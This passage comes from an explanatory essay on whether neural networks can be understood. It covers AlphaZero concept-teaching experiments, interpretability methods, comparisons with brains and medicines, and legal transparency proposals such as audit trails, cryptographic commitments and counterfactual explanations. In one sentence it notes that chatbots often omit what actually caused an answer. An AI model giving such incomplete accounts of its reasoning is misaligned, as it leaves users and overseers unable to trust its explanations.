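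3. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the teacher on fewer than a fifth of the moves in question. It studied some positions that illustrated the concept, and the researchers checked whether its moves improved in others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

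Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived. Many of the rest may have been familiar ideas or tricks that worked in only one position, so their removal is not evidence that people could not have learned them.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles and tried new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

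| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the variation between concepts alone implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but not by a wide margin.

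The study's larger weakness was its lack of a control group of players. The researchers compared their student networks with networks trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. Part of the grandmasters' improvement may have come from learning to expect odd moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it is less likely with top players, who look for such moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept.

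One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster placed a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further along the same diagonal, which invites Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. Although the bishop ends up in the same place, the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king, and a few moves later White can profitably give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. A keen amateur can follow the plan once someone has explained it.

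The concept behind the puzzle is harder to describe. In another puzzle for the same concept, White offers a pawn near its own king, and Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the two plans have in common. In their best description, the concept involves exploiting the opponent's weaknesses and improving the placement of pieces, which is true of much good chess. The grandmaster who studied this concept nevertheless went from solving none of the four puzzles to solving two. The player seems to have learned to use an idea that nobody could state, much as people recognise handwriting without being able to say how.

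This result counts against Fazi's argument more than any general objection does. AlphaZero and the grandmasters had no common experience in her sense, and the researchers did not translate the concepts into words. The grandmasters still learned something from examples, probably because they and the program played on the same board, under the same rules and with the same consequences for a bad move.

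### Do networks arrive at human concepts by themselves?

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's representations. These emerged during training, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Human players and the program apparently arrived at some of the same concepts because those concepts help to win. If a network's concepts depended only on its own computational nature, they would rarely resemble human ones.

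The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, extends this idea beyond chess. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows of real things, as pictures and text would be different shadows of the same world.

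Huh and colleagues measured convergence by comparing which pictures a vision model represents as similar with which of their captions a language model represents as similar. If each picture has ten nearest neighbours among 1,000, the score is the share of those ten that the two models have in common. Perfect agreement would give 1, and chance would give about 0.01. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the score reached only about 0.16. This is far above chance, but the models could still differ greatly.

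Networks could also agree with each other by converging on patterns that mean nothing to people. An adversarial alteration designed for one network often fools others, and Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the networks having learned similar features that people cannot see. The comparison with language models is more reassuring, because the text they learn from reflects distinctions that people draw.

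*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) compared human chess concepts with the representations in a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. The model's early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65% in deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations".

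A less dramatic explanation is that the last layers have to choose a move, and once the model has taken control of the centre into account, it may no longer need to represent it separately. Someone who adds up a bill can remember the total but forget the prices. Low accuracy shows that the human concept is hard to find in a layer, but not whether an alien concept or a half-finished calculation has replaced it. To find out, researchers would have to extract something from the deep layers and try to teach it, as in the experiment with the grandmasters.

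### Physics without puzzles

The question matters most where networks might discover something new about nature. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins, which includes the views of Mario Krenn, who works on AI for physics at the University of Tübingen. Krenn thinks computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. Krenn calls this a "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because physics aims to understand everything from first principles, though some scientists may be content with reliable predictions. Krenn hopes new tools, possibly AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

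Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who worked on the AlphaZero study, wants interpretability research to teach people at least some of what networks learn. Kim borrows from educational psychology the idea of a "zone of proximal development", which covers what learners cannot yet do alone but can do with help. A concept in this zone is worth trying to teach even if it is unfamiliar.

According to the excerpt, one obstacle to doing the same in physics is that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A chess player who finds the right move has succeeded, even if they cannot explain it. Scientists would probably be dissatisfied with methods they could not fully explain to colleagues, so a concept that people can use but cannot state would be a much smaller achievement in physics than in chess.

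The claim that networks use concepts people cannot grasp is therefore unproven, and the best available test counts against its general form. Five of the 13 chess concepts brought no improvement, but the players had seen only four worked examples of each. A convincing case would require a concept that a fairly simple program can learn from a few hundred examples but that skilled people cannot learn from the same examples, even with months of practice and several teaching methods. A pattern like the list of 10,000 random signs might qualify, but it would be a poor example of an insight beyond human reach because it has no structure to understand.

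The number of concepts may be a more serious obstacle than their strangeness. World chess champions needed hours of work to learn, imperfectly, the three or four ideas that Schut and colleagues taught each of them. If a network trained on all of biology, a much broader subject than chess, relied on 100,000 unfamiliar but learnable ideas, a scientist who mastered one every day would need about 274 years to learn them all.

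## Are machines more opaque than brains, people or medicines?

Even if nobody could learn all the concepts in a large network, that alone would not set AI apart. People rely on their brains, on one another's judgement and on medicines without fully understanding any of them. Opacity sets AI apart only if networks are more opaque than these things, or if their opacity matters more.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

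Many neuroscientists believe that they mainly lack data. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this belief in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely. The chip, the MOS 6502, ran the Apple I computer and has 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. Another team had photographed it under a microscope and built a simulation accurate enough to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording could therefore record or remove any simulated transistor while one of these games started up.

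| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each transistor in turn | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game, and the other 385 stopped only some games | No transistor belongs to a particular game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few transistors seemed to respond strongly to brightness | Those transistors have no direct connection with brightness |
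| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Reduce all the activity to six signals | Two matched the chip's clock, and one matched its switching between reading and writing memory | The signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

The first result is easy to misread. If only one game adds two numbers while it starts up, removing a transistor from the adding circuit would stop only that game, so the transistor would look like part of the game.

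All the methods missed how the chip is organised. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, using adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Electrical engineering students routinely learn this, so the failure is evidence of a weakness in the methods, not of a limit on whether people can understand the chip. It is also a warning for interpretability researchers, who often use similar methods, such as deleting units or looking for what activates them.

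Researchers can record and alter every part of a network, and rerun it on exactly the same input. Neuroscientists cannot do this with a human brain, which may also reorganise itself after damage. The simulated chip offered the same access as a network, but this was not enough to explain how the chip worked. However, Jonas and Kording used only three games, and they suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability researchers can arrange this kind of test by choosing inputs that differ in only one respect. A network should therefore be easier to understand than a brain of similar complexity.

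Schoeman (2025) suggests in *Epistemic opacity* that opacity may simply emerge in complex systems, since people are starting to struggle with networks much as they struggle with brains. If so, opacity is not specific to AI. But complexity cannot be the whole explanation, because microprocessors are also complex and people understand them. People can do so because designers built the chips from separate, named modules, whereas nobody designed the internal organisation of a brain or a trained network.

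### Reasons for a choice nobody made

People are also poor at explaining their own decisions. In an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people picked the more attractive face from two photographs. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

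In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues review evidence about human opacity and argue that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. A loan officer may decide partly on a first impression and then cite the applicant's income, yet nobody asks what happened in the officer's brain. We explain people's actions by their beliefs and aims, as in "Mary stayed at home because she is saving for a house". Zerilli and colleagues think that machines should offer explanations of this kind, and that explanations of their inner workings are often less useful.

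One possible cause of the double standard is that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think this is why people demand more explanation from algorithms, Emma Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society.

People have limited knowledge of their own minds, as the double-standard argument says, but it doesn't follow that people and machines need the same scrutiny. Hill points out in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that human opacity is familiar. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are similar from person to person. AI systems change quickly and differ in their training data and goals. An official's prejudice usually takes a form that others have seen before, while a network might discriminate in a new way that is harder to notice.

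This is a good reason to test machines more thoroughly than people, but a weaker reason to demand explanations of machines' decisions. A bank can run a network on 10,000 applications, change only the applicants' names, and run it again. It can't do this with a loan officer, who would get tired and remember the first round. A network is easier than a person to examine for any kind of discrimination that someone has thought to test for, but Hill's worry applies to the kinds that nobody has thought of.

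Another difference is that people tend to act later on the reasons they give. In a follow-up to the photograph experiment, people who saw the same pair of faces again kept choosing the one they had defended by mistake. In a similar experiment, researchers misled people about their own answers to a political question. Many still held the reversed opinion a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it. A reason can therefore misstate why someone made a decision but still be a good predictor of what they will do next.

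Other people help enforce this consistency. If a manager rejects one applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with less, colleagues will probably ask why. They can ask because they share the concept of experience and know roughly which cases it covers.

Software that explains a network's decisions often works differently. A common method fits a simple rule to the network's outputs for similar cases and presents the rule as the reason, but the rule has no effect on the network's later decisions. Chatbots are in between, because a reason that a chatbot has written can influence its later answers in the same conversation, but usually not its answers to other users. Chatbots also often leave out what caused an answer, as the tests with misleading hints showed. A company could make a model's reasons more like a person's by promising to correct any later decision that conflicts with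 them.

Explanations in terms of beliefs and aims also leave out too much when a machine malfunctions. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. It is accurate enough to say that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply, but engineers also needed to know that the software relied on a single sensor, which had given a false reading.

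### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and scientists are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. A clinical trial can show that a drug works without showing how.

Explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, because a plausible theory predicted that this would stop the cancer from coming back. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Defenders of opaque medical AI conclude that where theories are unreliable, doctors should judge a diagnostic system by its accuracy in careful tests. On this view, choosing a less accurate system because people can understand how it works would harm patients.

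This is a strong argument against demanding an explanation in every case, but a drug trial tests a stable substance in a defined group of patients. Aspirin will contain the same molecule next year, whereas a developer may retrain a network every month. Hospitals could solve this problem by using a fixed version of the network and requiring new tests before any change.

Changes in the cases a network has to deal with are harder to control. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) describes a network for climate models that could not handle sea-surface warming of more than 4°C, which took temperatures above those in its training data. Image classifiers similarly fail on familiar objects in unusual positions. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, avoids much of this difficulty because the library of known structures for single protein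 domains is almost complete, so few new cases differ much from the old ones.

Doctors also give drugs to patients who differ from those in the trials. But human bodies are broadly alike, which limits how differently a drug is likely to act in a new patient. There is no similar reason to expect a network's mistakes on unfamiliar inputs to be small.

Even an accurate system can be dangerous if hospitals use it for the wrong purpose. In a project on pneumonia, a neural network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home would have put those patients in great danger. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed its prediction. The researchers noticed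 the problem because a readable model trained on the same data contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

Defenders of opaque systems can reply that the hospital should test the system in the role it will actually have. Such a trial would probably have revealed the mistake, but only by exposing patients to it, so reading the rule was safer.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque medical systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This seems right. A doctor who knows about the intensive care can overrule the network, but one who receives only a risk score may not realise that it should be overruled.

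### When is a good record enough?

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, gave a general account, called computational reliabilism, of when people may believe the results of a computer simulation they cannot follow. On this account, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one whose results are trustworthy most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A good espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, while a lucky cup from an unreliable machine does not.

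The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works, but scientists do need grounds for calling a simulation reliable. Durán and Formanek list four:

- Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis checks whether models with different structures give the same result.
- The history of similar simulations shows how often they have succeeded or failed.
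- Experts can judge whether the results are credible, though this is weak evidence on its own.

Some of these grounds are weaker for neural networks. Verification requires equations that scientists wrote beforehand, and most networks have none for what they predict. Agreement between several networks also counts for less if they all learned from the same data, because they may have picked up the same misleading pattern. The main grounds left are validation and past performance.

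Buijsman and Durán add that the account does not specify how to combine the four grounds, or for what range of cases a model is reliable. A model's reliability can depend heavily on that range. Suppose a diagnostic network is right about 9,900 of 10,000 patients and wrong about the other 100, who are the only ones with a certain rare disease. The network is 99% reliable for patients in general but 0% reliable for those with the disease, and a patient who doesn't know they have it can't tell which figure applies.

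### Prediction and understanding

A reliable model may justify believing that something will happen, but scientists usually also want to know why. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that "link uncertainty", rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to knowing why. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to explain.

Her main subject is neural networks, but she first illustrates the point with a simpler case, the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counters, representing people of different races, stand on a board. A counter moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, although no counter needed most of its neighbours to be of its own kind. It doesn't matter whether someone runs the model on a computer,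 or in what programming language. But the model explains segregation in a real city only if there is evidence that people there move for such reasons.

Sullivan is right that scientists can ignore many details of a model. However, anyone who uses Schelling's model knows its main rule, and that knowledge is usually missing for a trained network.

Beisbart develops a similar objection in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025). To understand why a thunderstorm occurred, a scientist needs a roughly correct explanation, such as one based on a law, a cause or a mechanism. The scientist must also have good reason to accept the explanation and be able to use it, for instance to work out what would have happened in drier air. A network may predict the storm very well and may even contain such an explanation, but someone who has only trained and run the network typically cannot tell whether it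 contains one.

Better evidence for the link would not solve this problem. For example, there is excellent evidence that a falling barometer predicts storms, but the falling needle doesn't explain them. Beisbart also distinguishes this problem from opacity in Humphreys's sense. Nobody can follow every step of a traditional weather simulation, yet scientists know which physical laws it contains because programmers put them there.

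One apparent counterexample is a network trained on the orbits of the planets, from which researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had designed the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies and had built in two of Newton's other laws.

He accepts that scientists can learn about causes by running a model on different inputs. One climate model, trained on past data, reproduced the observed rise in temperature only when its inputs included human influence on the atmosphere. This is evidence that human activity caused some of the warming, provided the model tracks the real connection between the two and omits no other cause that changed at the same time. Scientists need knowledge from outside the model to check both conditions.

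Opaque networks cause much less trouble when scientists use them only to find ideas worth testing, as the philosopher Eamon Duede argues. For example, mathematicians who study knots suspected that a knot's geometry was related to an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time. Three of the measurements mattered most, and the mathematicians used these to formulate a conjecture. They corrected it after finding counterexamples, then proved the corrected version with a proof that does not depend on the network.

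A bank rarely has such an independent check on its decisions. It can find out whether the people it lent to repaid their loans, but not whether the people it turned down would have repaid theirs. Its record of success therefore leaves out the applicants who have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

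## What kinds of transparency have legal scholars proposed for algorithmic power?

Algorithmic power is the capacity to decide about people, or shape what they can do, through automated systems. A bank uses it when its model refuses a loan, which can decide whether someone buys a house, and the applicant has no say in how the model works. Governments have this power too. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes Colorado's computer system for public benefits. It imposed income and asset limits on breast cancer patients in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, although federal and state law did not allow such limits. It also asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars. The system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so patients who lost their coverage would have struggled to find out why.

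Programmers wrote Colorado's rules by hand, and no part of the system learned from data. The legal debate about algorithmic power therefore began with problems other than learned representations, and some of its proposals do not require anyone to understand a neural network.

Philosophers have given different reasons why those who hold such power owe people an explanation. Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), appeals to the individual's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know the rules to plan around them and to object when someone misapplies them. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, similarly connects explanation with the chance to challenge or appeal a decision. Seth Lazar argues that the powerful also owe explanations to the community as a whole, which cannot judge whether they use their power legitimately without knowing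 how they use it.

These reasons call for different disclosures. A bank's letter telling an applicant to pay off £5,000 of debt may be all the applicant needs, but it does not help voters judge whether the bank's lending is fair.

### Opening the system to the public or to inspectors

American law generally requires officials who take away a benefit to give notice and a chance to object. Citron wants to preserve both when a computer makes the decision. The person affected would receive an audit trail recording the facts of the case, who entered them, and every rule the system applied. Hearing officers, who decide appeals, tend to assume that computers make no mistakes. Agencies would train them to recognise this bias and require them to explain in detail where they relied on the computer.

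Vendors would release the source code to the public, and agencies would test each system on hypothetical cases written by independent experts, before launch and whenever the policy changed. A test case involving a breast cancer patient with too much in savings could have exposed the Colorado error.

Citron also argues that the usual cost-benefit analysis of procedures undervalues such checks. For example, paying an expert $20,000 to find an error that cost one child $2,000 in benefits would be worthwhile if the same error affected 1,000 other people, even though the expense would look absurd in a single case.

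Source code is much less informative when a system has learned from data. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that the code shows only the learning method, not the rule it produced. An audit trail has a similar weakness, because a complete list of the "rules" a network applied would consist of millions or billions of multiplications. The facts recorded in the trail would still be useful, since an applicant could notice that the bank had recorded the wrong income. Tests on invented cases work for any system the testers can run.

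Publishing everything can also do harm. Kroll and colleagues note that tax cheats could use published rules to avoid an audit, and that some decisions depend on other people's private data. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), Frank Pasquale proposes qualified transparency, which opens a system to chosen inspectors instead of everyone. Citron and Pasquale had already proposed in *The Scored Society* (2014) that regulators test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and that individuals get a meaningful chance to challenge their scores. Such testing requires access to the model but not an understanding of its inner workings.

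The usefulness of inspectors depends on who they are. *Transparent to whom* (2018) concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. Qualified transparency guarantees an audience but not a critical one, especially if the agency under inspection helps to choose the inspectors. Journalists and citizens could only partly provide the criticism that is missing. Bloch-Wehba (2021), in *Transparency's AI Problem*, finds that freedom-of-information laws already work poorly where private companies do the government's work, and that automated decisions make this worse.

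### Proof without disclosure

Even someone who has read the official rule may wonder whether the bank applied it in their case. Kroll and colleagues propose using two cryptographic tools to settle this doubt while keeping the rule secret. A *commitment* is like a sealed envelope whose contents outsiders cannot read and the owner cannot change. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about the contents is true without opening the envelope.

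A small example shows how this is possible. The bank in the section on theorems gave applicants 4 points for having a job and 3 for having savings, and approved anyone with at least 5 points. Suppose it wants to keep these values secret. It picks a secret key for each value and publishes only a "seal":

```
seal = remainder when 2^points * 3^key is divided by 23
```

| Item | Points (secret) | Key (secret) | Seal (public) |
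|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Savings | 3 | 4 | 4 |

For the job, 2^4 × 3^2 is 144, which leaves a remainder of 6.

An applicant with a job and savings should get 7 points. The bank tells the applicant this total and the sum of the two keys, which is 6. The applicant multiplies the two public seals, 6 × 4 = 24, and divides by 23, which leaves a remainder of 1. The formula also gives 1 for 7 points and a key of 6, because multiplying powers adds their exponents. So the total matches the sealed values, but the applicant cannot tell whether those are 4 and 3 or, for example, 5 and 2. All applicants check against the same two seals, so the bank cannot secretly use other values for some of them.

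With numbers this small, the bank could still cheat. If it wanted to give the applicant only 4 points, it could claim that the key was 5, which also produces a seal of 1. Real systems use enormous numbers, which should make finding a false key impractical.

The example covers only addition, and it reveals the total. A full zero-knowledge proof can also cover multiplication and comparisons, and therefore any program that finishes, while revealing nothing except that the decision follows from the rule. Applied to a bank, the method would work like this:

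1. Before it takes applications, the bank publishes a commitment to its complete rule, which could be all the weights of a network.
2. For each application, it publishes a commitment to the applicant's data and another to the decision.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision.
4. Applicants check the proof, and check that everyone's proof refers to the same committed rule.
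5. If a court later orders the bank to reveal the rule, the commitment shows whether the bank has changed it.

Lotteries need an extra step, because an official could keep drawing random numbers until a favoured person wins. Kroll and colleagues, who redesign the American visa lottery as an example, suggest combining a number from the applicant with one the agency committed to beforehand, so that neither side can control the result.

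The method works even if nobody understands the rule, so it suits a network with a billion weights as well as a table of points, though the network takes more computation. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies these tools to court surveillance orders, which must stay secret from the suspect, and reports that they run efficiently. The tools are harder to apply to large models. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an attempt to prove how a model was trained, for which the most compact kind of proof had required too much computation to be practical.

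Kroll and colleagues call the property they can prove *procedural regularity*, meaning that the decision-maker announced its rules in advance and applied them consistently. They stress that this property does not make the rules good. A bank could commit to a cruel rule and prove that it applied the rule to everyone. Similar proofs can also show, for example, that an applicant's score would have been the same if their gender had been different. But a rule that ignores gender might still penalise part-time work, which is more common among women.

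### What would have changed the decision?

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling people which different facts would have led to a different decision. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and states that it would have offered the loan at an income of £45,000. This gives the applicant some idea of what to do next, which a proof that the bank followed its rule does not.

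A counterfactual explanation states that the model gave its score because certain variables had certain values. It also states what different score the model would have given if those variables had specified other values and everything else were unchanged. Wachter and colleagues want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one in future. An applicant who really earns £50,000 learns from the example that the bank has the wrong figure. The bank can find counterfactuals by running the model on altered applications, so neither side needs to know how the model works inside.

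An obvious objection is that many counterfactuals are true at once. Suppose the bank uses this rule, with income and debt in thousands of pounds:

```
approve if  income - 3*debt + 3*(years in job)  is at least 30
```

An applicant with an income of £30,000, debts of £8,000 and three years in the job scores 30 − 24 + 9 = 15, which is 15 too few. Each of these changes would be just enough:

| Change | Typical difference between applicants | Change divided by typical difference |
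|---|---|---|
| £15,000 more income | £20,000 | 0.75 |
| £5,000 less debt | £4,000 | 1.25 |
| 5 more years in the job | 10 years | 0.5 |

Many combinations would also reverse the decision, such as £6,000 more income with £3,000 less debt. Wachter and colleagues accept this. Their ideal is the smallest change that would reverse the decision, but they leave open how to measure it. Less debt is a smaller change than more income when measured in pounds, but it is the largest of the three changes when measured against typical differences between applicants. They often prefer to give people several different counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can realistically change.

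The objection shows that the bank can choose what to reveal. It does not make any of the counterfactuals in the table false, because they do not contradict each other. If the same model added 15 points for living two streets away, the bank could truthfully tell the applicant about income and never mention the address. A law could prevent this by requiring the bank to list every fact that would have reversed the decision if it alone had changed. An inspector could easily check such a list for an application form with 30 questions.

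Counterfactuals also go out of date. The applicant may spend two years paying off debt, only to find that the bank has retrained its model. The advice would be much more valuable if the bank promised to honour it for a fixed period. The bank may worry that applicants will use the advice to game its model, but an applicant who pays off debt probably is a better risk. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, point out that people who change their behaviour to meet a criterion may acquire the quality it is meant to detect.

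A counterfactual explanation reveals what a decision depended on, even if the dependence is foolish. Wachter and colleagues describe someone who trusts people more for being Capricorns. A bank that used the same criterion could accurately tell an applicant that its decision would have been different if they had been born on another date.

### Why is this the rule?

Selbst and Barocas argue that calls for explanation often miss the question of justification, which is whether a decision should depend on a given factor. They call a model *inscrutable* if its rules are too numerous, complex and interdependent for people to follow, and *nonintuitive* if people can follow the rules but cannot see why they should hold. For example, the legal scholar Paul Ohm imagines advertisers choosing which shoes to show people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast, a rule that anyone can follow even though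 nobody can say why it works.

Interpretability research addresses inscrutability, but according to Selbst and Barocas, people usually rely on intuition to decide whether the rule it uncovers is acceptable. Intuition works well for catching obvious mistakes, but much less well for judging the strange patterns that make machine learning valuable. It also makes people too ready to invent explanations. One analyst found that workers who had installed their own web browser tended to do better in their jobs, and explained that such people make active, informed choices. Had the result been the opposite, someone could just as easily have said that people who keep the default browser get on with their work.

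Selbst and Barocas therefore want organisations to document how they built a model. The record would cover the values and constraints behind the project, how these shaped the model, and how people use its output. The choice of goal alone can determine who gets a loan. Suppose two people each want to borrow £1,000, and the bank loses the whole amount if they default:

| Applicant | Risk of default | Interest if repaid | Expected profit |
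|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | £30 | −£11.20 |
| B | 10% | £200 | £80 |

A bank would choose model A to minimise defaults or model B to maximise profit. Someone who examined only the weights of either model might never learn which goal the bank had chosen, or that it had considered another.

Organisations also need to document how they use a model's output, because the same model can have different effects. One lender might automatically reject everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 50%, while a credit union using the same model asks a loan officer to review everyone between 40% and 60%. Organisations could publish these records as impact assessments or hand them over in a lawsuit. Readers would need to understand the choices people made but not the network. But the organisation writes the record itself, and a careful process can still produce a rule that refuses people for bad reasons.

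*Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2019) makes a related distinction for the American government. *Fishbowl transparency* lets the public see what officials do, for example through open meetings and records. *Reasoned transparency* requires officials to justify what they do. An agency that published every weight of a network would provide a great deal of fishbowl transparency but almost no reasoned transparency.

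Coglianese and Lehr argue that an agency can give adequate reasons without explaining how the network reaches its results. The agency should state what the algorithm predicts and what it is designed to optimise, and report the algorithm's error rate on test cases. People who challenge a decision should also receive the data about themselves and evidence that the program ran correctly. Coglianese and Lehr recommend the methods of Kroll and colleagues for providing that evidence. They compare an algorithm to a thermometer. An inspector who fines a restaurant for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate and was used properly, but doesn't have to explain the physics behind it.

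The comparison works best for predictions that someone can check independently. Anyone can check a thermometer against a second one, but a bank can't check whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. Good overall accuracy can also hide frequent mistakes about a small group. Agencies could reduce this problem by publishing error rates for each group, at least for the groups they think to check.

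### A duty to use readable models

These proposals all take the model as given, but another approach is to regulate which models people may use. In November 2026, the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril proposed that lawmakers require interpretable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes. Guillaud (2026) quotes and endorses the proposal in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*. Following Cynthia Rudin, Kayser-Bril argues that if the explanations added to a black box are always right, the system is no longer a black box, and if they are sometimes wrong, nobody can trust them.

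An inspector can learn something useful from explanations that are right 95% of the time, so the dilemma is too strict in that case. It is much more serious for an applicant, who receives one explanation and cannot tell whether it is one of the 5% that are wrong.

Kayser-Bril also suggests that companies seldom offer readable models because customers will not pay for a short list of conditions they could apply in their heads, while a mysterious machine sells well.

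The proposal does not cover the hardest cases, because it applies only where the two kinds of model perform equally well. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, also prefer interpretable models to explanations added afterwards, but warn that such models are sometimes less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere. They want lawmakers to confront this loss of accuracy openly. Visible rules may justify a slightly less accurate model for an applicant, but perhaps not for a patient with a suspected tumour.

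Any such duty also has to specify who must prove what. A bank that has never tried to build a readable model can always claim that none would perform as well. Rudin's stronger proposal would bar black boxes from high-stakes decisions unless there is a compelling reason to use them, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use one. A weaker duty could have much the same effect if it required the bank to search for a readable model and publish the results.

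This is the only proposal here that lets someone read the rule itself, but a readable rule may not make sense. A model with five such rules could still include Ohm's breakfast fruit, so the documentation that Selbst and Barocas want would remain useful.

### Does seeing a system give anyone power over it?

Ananny and Crawford (2018) wrote the best-known general critique of these ideas, *Seeing without knowing*. They argue that calls for transparency assume that seeing a system leads to insight, insight to knowledge, and knowledge to the ability to govern the system and hold it accountable. Each step can fail. Someone can look at a system without understanding it, especially if the owner releases so many documents that the important ones are hard to find. The system may have changed by the time anyone has studied it. And people who do understand it may have no way to make its owner act. Ananny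 and Crawford list ten such limitations, and want people to look beyond a system's insides to the people and institutions around it.

The critique is convincing against disclosure alone, because a bank could publish its weights without giving any applicant a new right. It is less convincing against proposals that attach consequences to what people find. Citron would give the audit trail to someone entitled to a hearing, where the hearing officer can overrule the computer. Kroll and colleagues would let a court compare the rule with the published commitment and punish a bank that lied.

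Colorado's benefits system provides evidence for both sides. Citron asked for the programmers' rule tables and notes but received only the corrections to the tables. Those corrections were enough to document serious errors. But knowing about such errors has not prevented them elsewhere. In a later article, excerpted in The Living Library, Citron writes that the same faults persist in government systems and have in some cases worsened.

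### If networks stayed opaque forever

Most of these proposals would survive permanent opacity, because they never required anyone to understand the network.

| Proposal | What people learn | Who learns it | Effect of permanent opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public source code | How the system works | Everyone | Reveals only the learning method |
| Audit trail | Facts and rules behind one decision | The person affected | The facts stay useful, the rules do not |
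| Qualified transparency | How the system behaves in tests | Chosen inspectors | Testing continues, but inspectors cannot read the rule |
| Commitments and proofs | That one rule produced every decision | Everyone | None |
| Counterfactuals | What would have changed one decision | The person affected | None |
| Documentation | Why people built the model as they did | The public or a court | None |
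| Reasoned transparency | Purpose, error rates and checks | The public and the person affected | Little, if error rates count as reasons |
| Duty to use readable models | The rule itself | Anyone allowed to see the model | Applies only where readable models are good enough |

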